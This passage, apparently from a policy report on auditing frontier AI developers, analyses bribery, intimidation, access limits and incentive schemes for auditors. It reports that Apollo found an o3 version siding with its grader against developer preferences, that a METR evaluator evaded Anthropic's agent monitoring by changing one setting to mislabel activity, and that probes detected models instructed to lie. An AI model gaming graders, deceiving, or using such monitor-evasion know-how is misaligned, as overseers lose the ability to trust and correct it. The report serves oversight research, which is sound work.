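They defend the assumption by pointing out that people are often promoted, or paid once for many tasks, without being able to tell how much any one decision contributed. That defence is weak for an AI audit, because a developer would notice a charge larger than its loss from an adverse report. A regulator would also struggle to justify a charge that depended on a coin toss. Milder versions of the idea are already common. Managers often don't know whether an audit is routine or a response to suspicious figures, and shop staff don't know which customer is a mystery shopper.

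### When a go-between arranges the bribe

So far the developer has mostly had to guess, but it could hire someone to find out what each side knows. *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) studies this using the example of a property developer who needs permission to build, an inspector who looks for endangered species on the site, and a criminal who arranges bribes between them.

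Suppose the permission is worth 100. The governor who grants it could prevent any bribe by paying the inspector slightly more than 100 for reporting evidence. Instead, he gives the developer and the inspector each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the inspector reports evidence, the governor refuses permission and compares the numbers. Whoever has a number at least twice the other's wins slightly more than 100, and otherwise nobody wins. Each wins a quarter of the time, so the governor pays about 50 on average, half of what the guaranteed reward would cost.

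Suppose the developer offers the inspector 50 to hide the evidence, so that each would gain 50. People with high numbers would rather try for the prize. Suppose, then, that both accept only with numbers up to 0.8. If an inspector with 0.8 hears that the developer has accepted, she knows that the developer's number is between 0 and 0.8. She therefore has an even chance of winning and expects slightly more than 50 by refusing, so she refuses. This makes the developer warier of the inspectors who still accept, and the same reasoning repeats until nobody accepts. Other bribes fail in the same way. Unlike Ortner and Chassang's secret reward, this scheme leads the inspector to report every piece of evidence she finds.

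But the criminal can undo it. He asks the developer and the inspector to show him their numbers in private. If neither number would win, he tells the inspector to hide the evidence and charges the developer 100. If one would win, he tells her to report it. Nobody has a reason to refuse, and half of the evidence stays hidden.

To stop him, the governor keeps a third random number, z, secret until the end. A player now wins only if z times their own number is at least as large as the other player's. If the inspector holds 0.8 and the developer 0.4, the inspector wins when z is at least 0.5, so even someone who has seen both numbers can't tell whether she will win. To arrange a bribe, the criminal would have to pay people enough to reveal their numbers honestly, and Clausen and Stapenhurst show that this costs at least as much as the bribe would save. The average payout is still about 50, and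 they prove that no bribery-proof scheme can cost less.

Applied to a safety audit, Clausen and Stapenhurst's scheme would sometimes award a prize to the developer of a dangerous system when the auditor exposed it. They can lower the developer's odds of winning, but at a higher cost. In one version, the scheme pays the auditor about 56 on average and the developer about 6, for a total of about 62. Clausen and Stapenhurst think it might be usable in practice but see it more as a starting point. It also requires evidence that the auditor can prove, and many AI audit findings do not meet that standard.

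### Acting without a complaint

A developer may not need to pay for silence if it can threaten the auditor instead. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a principal who receives private messages from a monitor and decides whether to intervene against an agent. The agent can see whether the principal intervenes, but it can't see the messages. If the principal intervenes after every complaint and at no other time, an intervention proves that the monitor complained. The agent can then keep the monitor silent by threatening severe retaliation after any intervention, and it never has to carry out the threat.

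The principal can make the agent's threat to punish monitors who complain harder to sustain by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. The agent then has to punish some monitors who kept quiet, or its threat loses its force. A monitor who did complain can also claim that the intervention was random.

These figures come from an example by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, adapted here to a developer, an auditor and a regulator. The developer gains 5 by hiding a problem and loses 10 if the regulator inspects. When the regulator inspects a guilty developer, the auditor gains 4 if the auditor gave the warning and 1 if not. The developer loses 20 for each unit of harm it does to the auditor.

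If the regulator inspects after every warning and in 2% of cases without one, the developer can silence the auditor by threatening it with slightly more than 4 units of harm after any inspection. Inspections and retaliation then reduce the developer's gain from 5 to about 3.2 on average. If the regulator instead inspects after half of all warnings and in about 5% of cases without one, the developer faces an expected loss of 5 whether it lets the auditor warn the regulator or silences the auditor. When it silences the auditor, the loss comes mostly from retaliation. Because the two losses are equal, the developer no longer gains by hiding the problem.

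Ignoring half of the warnings lets the regulator inspect fewer developers who have done nothing wrong. The auditor's protection depends on the ratio between the inspection rates with and without a warning, so if the regulator acted on every warning, it would have to inspect in about 10% of cases without one to give the same protection.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite research on a World Bank programme in Kenya in which local communities failed to report blatant corruption because they feared being cut off from later projects. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a similar reason to keep quiet. Ending access may also cost the developer much less than the example assumes. If each unit of harm to the evaluator cost the developer 2 instead of 20, the regulator would have to inspect about 22% of the cases in which it received no warning, even while acting on only half of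 the warnings it did receive.

Random inspections burden honest developers and give cover to auditors who make false accusations out of malice. They also require a regulator that can credibly promise to ignore some warnings, which would be hard to defend if a system it had been warned about later caused harm. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest scrambling some answers as they are collected, so that the principal (here, the regulator) does not know which complaints are real. A regulator might accept this for minor breaches, but it would do better to act on every warning that a model could help someone build a weapon, and to carry out more unprompted inspections.

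An absence of warnings is also hard for a regulator to interpret, since it can mean that developers are behaving well or that auditors are afraid to complain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first making it safe to complain, then raising the inspection rates with and without a warning by the same proportion. A regulator might begin by inspecting after 10% of warnings and in 1% of cases without one, then move to 50% and 5%. Because the ratio stays the same, complaining is no riskier than before, so a fall in warnings suggests that misconduct has fallen.

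Random inspections by the regulator can hide the source of a warning only if the warning is confidential. If an auditor publishes an adverse report under its own name, the developer knows whom to blame. Even a private warning is easy to trace if only one outside team has seen the evidence and the inspectors go straight to that evidence. Broader inspections would make the source harder to identify, as would letting several evaluators and the developer's own staff use the same confidential channel.

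## What the developer controls and what access gives the auditor

A developer can get the report it wants from an honest and competent auditor, without bribing anyone or asking anyone to lie, because it decides most of what the auditor sees. It usually controls which model version the auditor tests, how long the auditor has, and access to tools, logs, documents and staff. It often has a say over publication too.

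### How a developer can shape an honest report

The choice of model version matters because behaviour changes during training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, because signs that a model is covertly pursuing its own aims may appear midway and disappear before the final version. Apollo has compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, while a late version did so 87% of the time. An auditor with access to only one of these versions could describe it accurately and still mislead readers about the other.

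The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was limited in scope as well as time. The investigators could not query the model involved (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*), and they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI published its own analysis of that, but the investigators did not check it.

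Tools and computing power limit how much evidence an auditor can review. In the same investigation, the AI-assisted analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000 in AI model credits. An auditor with a tenth of that budget would have had to rely on samples or the developer's summary.

A developer that knows when the auditor will look can behave well at those times. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 periods. If the company knows which four reports the auditor will check, it can report those honestly and inflate the other eight by five percentage points, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. If the auditor instead chooses the four at random and keeps the choice secret, a company that inflates eight reports has only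 a 1 in 495 chance that all four checks fall on honest ones.

A developer can also protect an inflated figure by supplying fewer records. Suppose it claims that its monitoring catches 40% of rule-breaking by AI agents, and the true figure is 35%. With 1,000 records, Burnat and Davidson's test allows for a chance error of about 3 percentage points, so the auditor would challenge the claim. With 100 records, the test allows for almost 10 points, and the claim passes. An auditor can prevent this by insisting on a minimum number of records. Burnat and Davidson's results come from simulations and don't show how often real companies do such things.

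Accurate documents can leave out important information. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe court disputes over software that analyses DNA evidence. When experts inspected the source code of one program, FST, they found a design choice that was not apparent from its documentation and later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Defendants have also asked for the source code of a similar program, TrueAllele, but courts refused in 21 of 24 cases. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22", because defendants have to show why they need access and often can't do so without it. An auditor who must justify every request to the developer has the same problem.

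Employees can fill some of these gaps, since they know about undocumented practices. But the developer may choose whom the auditor interviews. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when evaluators are present.

A developer that controls publication can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluator publishes. Suppose a developer with an unsafe system hires four auditors in turn, each with an independent 50% chance of finding the problem, and withdraws from any audit that finds it. The developer would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one honest clean report.

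### From outputs to decision logs

With *black-box* access, the lowest level, an auditor can send requests to a model and read the answers, as any customer could. With somewhat more access, the auditor can see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, and then the *activations*, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs. With full or *white-box* access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training records cover the data, tasks and rewards used to train the model. Decision logs, incident reports and board minutes may show whether the company's managers knew of a problem before release and what they did about it, which no test of the model can reveal.

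Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They think frontier developers in general should begin with AAL-1, the best existing practice in January 2026, and that the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the developer serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so for now even a good audit can't rule out the possibility that the developer deceived the auditor.

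Deeper access can expose trade secrets and users' data, so it helps to know how much an auditor gains from it. In a study published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured this gain by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or examples it had, and the probe's size, which served as a measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

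The first of the three tasks was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. The second used 1,500 small models and a dishonest developer, who sometimes replaced the model's real answer to a query with its answer to a different query, chosen to look plausible. The probe had to detect these substitutions. The third task was to detect lies by four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These models lied because they were instructed to, and the probe could not see the instructions.

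The first row of the table shows how far the average error fell, in percentage points. The other rows show a score for telling honest answers from dishonest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access to the model | More queries or examples | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring unequal treatment | Error falls by 1 to 3 | Error falls by 4 to 10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 2 to 10 |
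| Detecting substituted answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | First internal layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Adds at most 0.035 |

Internal access hardly helped to measure unequal treatment, because the inequality shows in the model's outputs, and an auditor can measure it by collecting more of them. In the second task, where the developer was the one cheating, probes given only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many answers they had. Many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer, but Goyal and colleagues note that an auditor needs a sophisticated probe and many samples to catch a developer that tries.

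For lie detection, more data partly made up for less access. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no internal access scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 of a probe with 100 conversations and one internal layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, the score was 0.98. If a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals, an auditor could ask for many more conversations instead and lose fairly little. Cen and colleagues suggest similar substitutions for disputes in court.

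These scores probably overstate how well lie detection would work in a real audit. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies missing from their training examples, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the probes for two of the models performed close to chance, and adding training examples often made performance worse. Goyal and colleagues also did not measure the value of weights, training data or decision logs.

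### The best-informed auditor has the most to lose

Access makes an audit more informative by helping the auditor find unsafe systems. A clean report from an auditor that finds 90% of them is much stronger evidence of safety than one from an auditor that finds 30%. But access is also valuable to the auditor, and the developer can take it away. An evaluator with a customer's access loses little if the developer stops cooperating, because it can open an account like anyone else, but one that works in the developer's office could lose the work its reputation depends on.

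In the earlier example with a reviewer who always looked, access worth $5 million required a penalty of about $8 million. If deeper access is worth $20 million, the penalty has to be about $33 million. It may have to be even larger, because few outsiders can contradict an auditor who has seen what nobody else has. If the reviewer contradicts only 30% of false clean reports instead of 70%, the penalty has to rise to $100 million.

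Giving a second evaluator the same access would make it more likely that the first evaluator's report could be contradicted. If a contract guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator reported, the developer would have little to threaten the evaluator with until the contract came up for renewal. It also helps if the evaluator has other work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says his organisation could survive if developers refused to deal with it, because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with them.

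### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment at a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting was enough to mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot this.

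That flaw was in the company's live systems, so testing the model from outside would not have revealed it. Embedded evaluators can also follow up on surprising answers quickly and compare what managers tell them with what they observe. They can examine sensitive material on company machines, which is safer than sending it over the internet. If an incident occurs, they already know the systems and have permission to use them.

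Developers have reasons to resist embedded assessments. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets, although company laptops, activity logs and a waiting period before joining a competitor reduce this risk. Evaluators may also find something embarrassing, and their records could end up in court. This happened when a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them run these risks. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and those who spend months inside one company have less time to test other companies' models.

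For the audience, the main danger is capture, because the evaluators work beside the developer's staff. Other industries accept this risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. But those inspectors work for a public body, and the plant can't send them away. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. With rotation, though, each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

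On balance, Charnock and colleagues favour embedded assessments and think they should be continuous, because a developer's internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government agency.

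In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged ongoing access, desks, company laptops, and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors, whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman later made a pledge for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic also announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture that same month. METR's terms at Anthropic, which give the company no veto over METR's findings, come close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. But Charnock and colleagues think every evaluator should have full editorial control, and evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

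### When the developer learns the tests

Information can also leak from the auditor to the developer. A developer that has seen the test questions can train its model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the model may then score well without being any safer.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, tests ability rather than safety, but a safety test could be compromised in the same way. The research institute Epoch AI created it with money from OpenAI, which announced a record score on it in December 2024. Epoch disclosed the funding only around that time. By January 2025 it was public that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch itself would hold back a separate set to check results. Nobody has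 shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not confirm that it kept it.

In a 2025 position paper, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued that outside evaluations of proprietary AI need mutual privacy, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. One way to provide it is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs safety tests in such an enclave and protects both the model and the test questions, even if the developer and auditor don't trust each other. Another possibility is for an AI model to inspect the secrets of both sides.

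In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. A joint report, *Double Blind Evals*, explains the method, and MINT Research summarises it. Google supplied the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, supplied unused questions from an existing safety test. Both went into an enclave on Google's servers, and no code ran there until both sides had approved it. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

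The code itself can be a trade secret, which makes it hard for the other side to approve. Each side was therefore allowed to hide parts of its code, as long as those parts used only operations from an approved list, none of which could send data out. AVERI could then approve the code without reading the hidden parts.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting all of Google's code to fit the method was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some parts that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Google's own services also verified that the enclave was running the approved code, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was the fastest and cheapest of its family, had been on general release for a year, and fitted on a single chip. According to the report, the computing overhead was below 5%, and legal agreements and code review were the larger burden. The public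 learned how the method works, but AVERI's report to Google was confidential and neither organisation published a safety score.

An enclave also protects only partly against collusion, because it can keep an honest auditor's questions from the developer but cannot stop a dishonest auditor from sharing them. It does not guarantee that the model inside is the one customers use, either. An independent party would have to compare the two, perhaps by calculating a digital fingerprint of each.

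### Publishing facts or only conclusions

Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of assessor. Some produce facts, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Others analyse existing evidence and judge how much risk it implies, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage. Shlegeris thinks the two kinds of work require different skills, and he expects developers to produce most of the relevant facts themselves once the risks become serious. He therefore sees little advantage in one organisation doing both.

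Having one organisation publish test results and another interpret them can also make collusion harder, because readers can see when the interpretation is more favourable than the results justify. This doesn't help if the developer supplies false information, because even an honest analyst will then reach the wrong conclusion.

Shlegeris also asks whether an assessor's conclusion depends on facts missing from the report, which he calls "evidence-laundering" without meaning it as a criticism. The term applies if an auditor writes only that private evidence looks reassuring, but not if the auditor reports that a monitoring system caught 62 of 100 planted attacks, even though readers have to take the auditor's word for that result. A reviewer who repeats the planted attacks can contradict the reported result, but would find almost nothing to contradict in a bare statement that the evidence looks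 reassuring.

Developers will share more with an auditor who keeps their secrets by publishing only conclusions. This also protects the secrets that some auditors have, such as the questions they use to test for dangerous abilities. Reports that make it easy to compare developers put pressure on the worst performers, but they also discourage developers from sharing information. Shlegeris says that METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report* hard to use for such comparisons.

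### Whether silence should count against a developer

When a developer refuses to show its evidence, readers may reasonably suspect that the evidence is bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can prove its score at no cost. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 60, the two best developers disclose theirs. The other three average 40, so the developer with 60 discloses too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 discloses as well. Only the worst developer stays silent, and readers correctly infer that its score is 20.

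The argument depends on readers knowing that the developer has evidence to disclose. A developer that never ran the tests can truthfully say that it has none. The argument also depends on disclosure doing the developer no harm. Suppose instead that proving a score means revealing trade secrets worth 15 points to the developer. If the developers with scores of 20 and 40 are silent, readers' best guess for each is 30. The one with 40 would gain 10 points by disclosing but lose 15, so it stays silent.

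Shlegeris describes a dilemma for an auditor who has to score these two developers. If the auditor gives both its best guess of 30, the worse developer gains 10 by being secretive. If it gives both 20, the better developer can gain 20 by disclosing, which outweighs the 15 it loses by giving up its secrets, so it discloses. But if the secrets are worth 25, the better developer will still keep quiet, and its score will be too low. Readers then can't treat the auditor's scores as its best guesses. The developer's own staff know that its safety is better than the score suggests, so the developer can also tell them that the auditor doesn't understand the company.

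Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI developers on safety. It initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

An auditor could avoid part of the dilemma by publishing two scores, one for what the developer has proved and one for the auditor's best guess, along with a list of the requests the developer refused. If regulators and customers based their decisions on the first score, developers would have a reason to disclose, and the auditor wouldn't have to pretend that withholding information proves a system is dangerous.

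### What a regulator can deter with outputs alone

A regulator can test a system's outputs even if the developer keeps everything else secret. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is enough. In its model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator wants systems that follow the rules to earn more than the fee on average, and systems that break them to earn no more than the fee. Developers whose systems break the rules will then choose to stay out, because they know more about their systems than the regulator does.

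Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve this exactly when the patterns of output that break the rules form a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convexity means that a random mixture of systems that break the rules must also break them.

Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a medical model has to be right more than 65% of the time for each of two equally large groups of patients. Model A is right 90% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second, and model B is the reverse, so both break the rule. A developer can follow the rule without improving either model by assigning each patient to A or B at random, which gives the right answer 70% of the time for both groups.

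Whatever licence the regulator offers, the mixture earns the average of what A and B would earn, so if neither can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator therefore has to exclude a system that its rule allows or admit one that its rule forbids. It could instead enforce a minimum accuracy across all patients, but A and B would each score 70% and pass.

Checklists usually have the same weakness, even if the regulator could enforce each item alone. A cautious regulator can forbid every mixture of forbidden systems, but this shuts out some developers that follow the rules. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a regulator that checked for three forbidden patterns one at a time gave a licence to a developer that mixed them equally, but a regulator that also checked for mixtures did not. In another experiment, on classifying pictures of birds, the regulator wanted to discourage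 models that relied on the background. A model trained to do well on unusual pictures earned the maximum licence value of 250, while an ordinary model could not recover its fee of 15.

Output tests cannot enforce rules about things that don't affect the outputs, such as how a developer protects its weights from theft. They also work only if the answers come from the system the regulator means to test. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, no number of final answers was enough to reveal that the developer had substituted some of them. A regulator that suspects this kind of deception needs access to more than the outputs.

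## When nobody knows whether the system is safe

Even with full access, an auditor may finish its work unsure whether a system is safe, and the developer may be just as unsure. This shared uncertainty makes collusion easier, because a favorable report is hard to challenge when nobody can show that it was a lie. But the developer and the auditor may also be unsure what an independent reviewer will conclude, which discourages collusion by making any false report risky.

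### Doubt about the system and doubt about the verdict

Suppose an auditor believes there is a 40% chance that a system is dangerous but reports 10% after a hint from the developer. This is collusion, but the report will look right if the system does no harm. If it does cause harm, the auditor can say that events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

Readers would need a long record to catch this auditor. If it reported a 10% chance of danger for each of 20 unrelated systems, the probability that at least five would prove dangerous is about 95% if the true chance was 40% each time, but only about 4% if it was 10%. Frontier auditors have examined few systems, and a dangerous one may take years to cause visible harm.

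A reviewer also helps less when the evidence is ambiguous. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked every report contradicted 70% of false clean reports and 10% of true adverse ones, and a penalty of 50 was enough to deter collusion. If ambiguity changes those rates to 45% and 35%, the penalty has to rise to 550.

Collusion is easier to deter when the colluders can't predict the reviewer's verdict. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of flaw, and the reviewer always catches seven kinds and always misses three. A developer and auditor who know which three it misses will hide only those, and the reviewer will never contradict them. A larger penalty won't deter them, because they never incur it. If they don't know which kinds it misses, each flaw they hide has a 70% chance of being caught, and the penalty of 50 is again enough to deter them. If they hide two flaws of different kinds,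 the chance that the reviewer catches at least one is 93%.

Partial knowledge also helps the colluders. If they can work out that the reviewer has only a 60% chance of catching a particular flaw, the penalty has to rise from 50 to 80. A penalty of 150 would deter them from hiding any flaw they think the reviewer has at least a 46% chance of catching. As with secret rewards, the audience can also keep them uncertain, by having the reviewer pick its tests at random and reveal them only after the auditor has reported. If the reviewer runs the same tests every year, the pair gradually learns what those tests miss. Unpredictability alone isn't enough, though, because a reviewer whose verdicts are random deters nobody.

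### How much a safety judgement can tell anyone

Many alignment assessments test the model alone. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that such tests cannot show how a system will behave in use, because that also depends on its users and its scaffold (the software and instructions around the model). In the paper's stress test, the same scaffold raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged, so an auditor can't assume that a scaffold that improves one model will improve another.

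Judging models that don't exist yet is even harder. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could assess whether a developer's alignment techniques will still work on its models in three, six and twelve months. They think this would take substantial experimental resources, access to particularly sensitive systems, and expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers. Few people outside the developers have that expertise, so the auditor and the reviewer may both be guessing.

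These assessments can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and an assessment is right 80% of the time for both dangerous and safe systems. A result indicating danger raises the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 31%, while a result indicating safety lowers it to about 3%. That difference should matter to a developer deciding whether to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that such work could find weaknesses before they affect the next large training run and inform decisions about how fast to develop frontier models.

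The critics would probably accept much of this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment* objects to drawing conclusions about deployment from model tests alone. It asks evaluators to hold the scaffold fixed, report the configuration they tested, and state which claims about deployment their evidence supports. But even a good assessment may be too weak to expose a dishonest auditor. In the example, more than two-thirds of the systems the test flags are safe, so an auditor who dismisses a warning will usually turn out to be right.

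Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. Auditors could also give a probability for each major conclusion, because a reviewer could contradict a probability more easily than a phrase such as "low risk".

### Reading ambiguous evidence kindly

An auditor who would like a system to be safe may come to believe that it is. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, then reads five unrelated transcripts, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one. Together, they should raise the estimate to about 46%. But each transcript is weak evidence, and the auditor can find an innocent explanation for each. If it treats all five as neutral, it will still sincerely report a 10% chance of danger.

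Like a captured auditor's sincere clean reports, this isn't collusion, and penalties for lying do little to prevent it. It would help more if the auditor wrote down what would count as a warning before seeing the transcripts, or if someone with no stake in the result read them separately.

A small payment can change what people say about their own impressions. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes work by Weaver and Prelec in which people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. When people earned a small bonus for each name they said they recognised, they claimed to recognise significantly more of the invented names. The effect almost disappeared when the experimenters told them that they would earn most by answering truthfully.

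The participants were not auditors, and some may have lied for the bonus. But recognising a name is like judging a transcript in that only the person doing it knows what their impression was. The result suggests that people can correct at least part of such a bias if they have a reason to. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people asked only how much of their earnings they would donate said 77% on average, while those whose donations were real gave 44%. The stated average fell to 47% when people were told that honesty would earn them the most.

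### Why paying for agreement suppresses alarms

If the truth will eventually come out, an audience can pay auditors for accuracy. Lehmann notes that this works even if only a few reports are checked, as long as every report has some chance of being checked. It fails if the event being forecast would make the payment worthless. A forecaster who gets paid only if a firm survives does best to report zero risk of bankruptcy. An auditor whose reward for accuracy comes from the developer has a similar reason to understate a risk that could ruin the developer.

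When the audience can't wait to find out whether the system is safe, the simplest alternative is to have two auditors examine it separately and pay them if they agree. Von Ahn and Dabbish used this idea in a computer game in which two players earned points by giving an image the same label. Lehmann points out that this rewards players for giving the label they expect from each other, even if they know a more precise one. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx types "lynx" because they expect the other player to recognise only a lynx.

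In a safety audit, the information lost in this way may be the warning that a system is dangerous. Suppose again that one system in ten is dangerous and that each auditor's tests give the right answer 80% of the time. The auditors' errors are unrelated. An auditor who tests 100 systems will, on average, see signs of danger in 26, of which 8 are dangerous and 18 are safe.

An auditor who sees signs of danger should put the chance of real danger at 31%. The other auditor will see the same signs 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, so the chance that it agrees is only

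0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38.

If the other auditor is honest, the auditor gets paid 38% of the time for saying "danger" and 62% of the time for saying "safe". An auditor who cares only about the payment will therefore never report danger, even if nobody bribes it or hints at what it should say. The audience will lose all 8 true alarms along with the 18 false ones.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which pays each auditor for how well its report predicts the other's. Each auditor says only "danger" or "safe". The audience knows how common danger is and how accurate the tests are, so it works out from each report the chance that the other auditor will say "danger". That chance is 38% if the first auditor says "danger" and 22% if it says "safe".

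The audience then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports the probabilities it believes. Under the quadratic rule, the score is twice the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. The table shows the resulting scores.

| This auditor says | Other auditor says "danger" | Other auditor says "safe" |
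|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| "Safe" | −0.23 | 0.91 |

An auditor who sees signs of danger now has an expected payoff of 0.53 for reporting danger and 0.47 for reporting "safe". An auditor who sees no such signs expects 0.66 for reporting "safe" and 0.60 for reporting danger. Each auditor therefore does best by reporting honestly if the other does too. This works because signs of danger only have to raise the probability that the other auditor also reports danger, even if that probability stays below one half.

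But the scheme depends on the auditor and the audience making the same forecast. In this example, an auditor does better by reporting danger only if it thinks the other auditor is at least 30% likely to report it too. If it has found a flaw it knows the other auditor's tests will miss, the chance of agreement may be just 20%, and the scheme rewards it for not reporting the danger. The same happens if the auditor thinks only 1% of systems are dangerous, because even after seeing signs of danger it expects agreement only 22% of the time. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for such opinions separately, ideally before the work begins. In a related scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict everyone else's, so the organiser doesn't have to know their starting assumptions.

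The gaps between the scores are also small, so the payment per point has to be large. If a careful audit costs $10,000 more than saying "safe" without looking, an auditor has to earn about $680,000 a point to make the work worthwhile. Miller and colleagues show that the payments can also be scaled up to outweigh a bribe. To resist an offer of $1 million to hide signs of danger, an auditor would need about $18 million a point. The pay for saying "safe" would then vary by about $20 million depending on what the other auditor said.

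### When both auditors always say "safe"

If both auditors say "safe" about every system, each earns 0.91 points per audit. Two honest auditors average 0.63. Neither colluding auditor has a reason to tell the truth, because an auditor who says "danger" while the other says "safe" earns only 0.70. At $680,000 a point, each makes about $190,000 more per audit than an honest auditor and also saves the $10,000 cost of doing the work. The developer would welcome this arrangement and wouldn't have to pay for it.

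Miller and colleagues recognise that raters might collude. With at least three raters, the organiser can deduct each rater's score from another rater's payment, so that the payments always add up to zero. The group then can't gain money by agreeing to say "safe", though its members still avoid the work. The organiser can also wait until the reports are in, then choose at random which ones to compare. Miller and colleagues suggest bringing in an outside expert if the pattern of reports still looks suspicious. They compare this to a university provost who normally accepts departments' promotion recommendations but examines the candidates personally when a department's pattern looks odd.

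People do find such arrangements in practice. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people online for a Halloween game. Each player in a small group secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house, then told a clown which kind it was. There were two types of house, which gave out the sweets in different proportions, so one player's sweet was a clue to the others'. Each player's bonus depended on how their claim compared with other players' claims. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they played 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of past claims.

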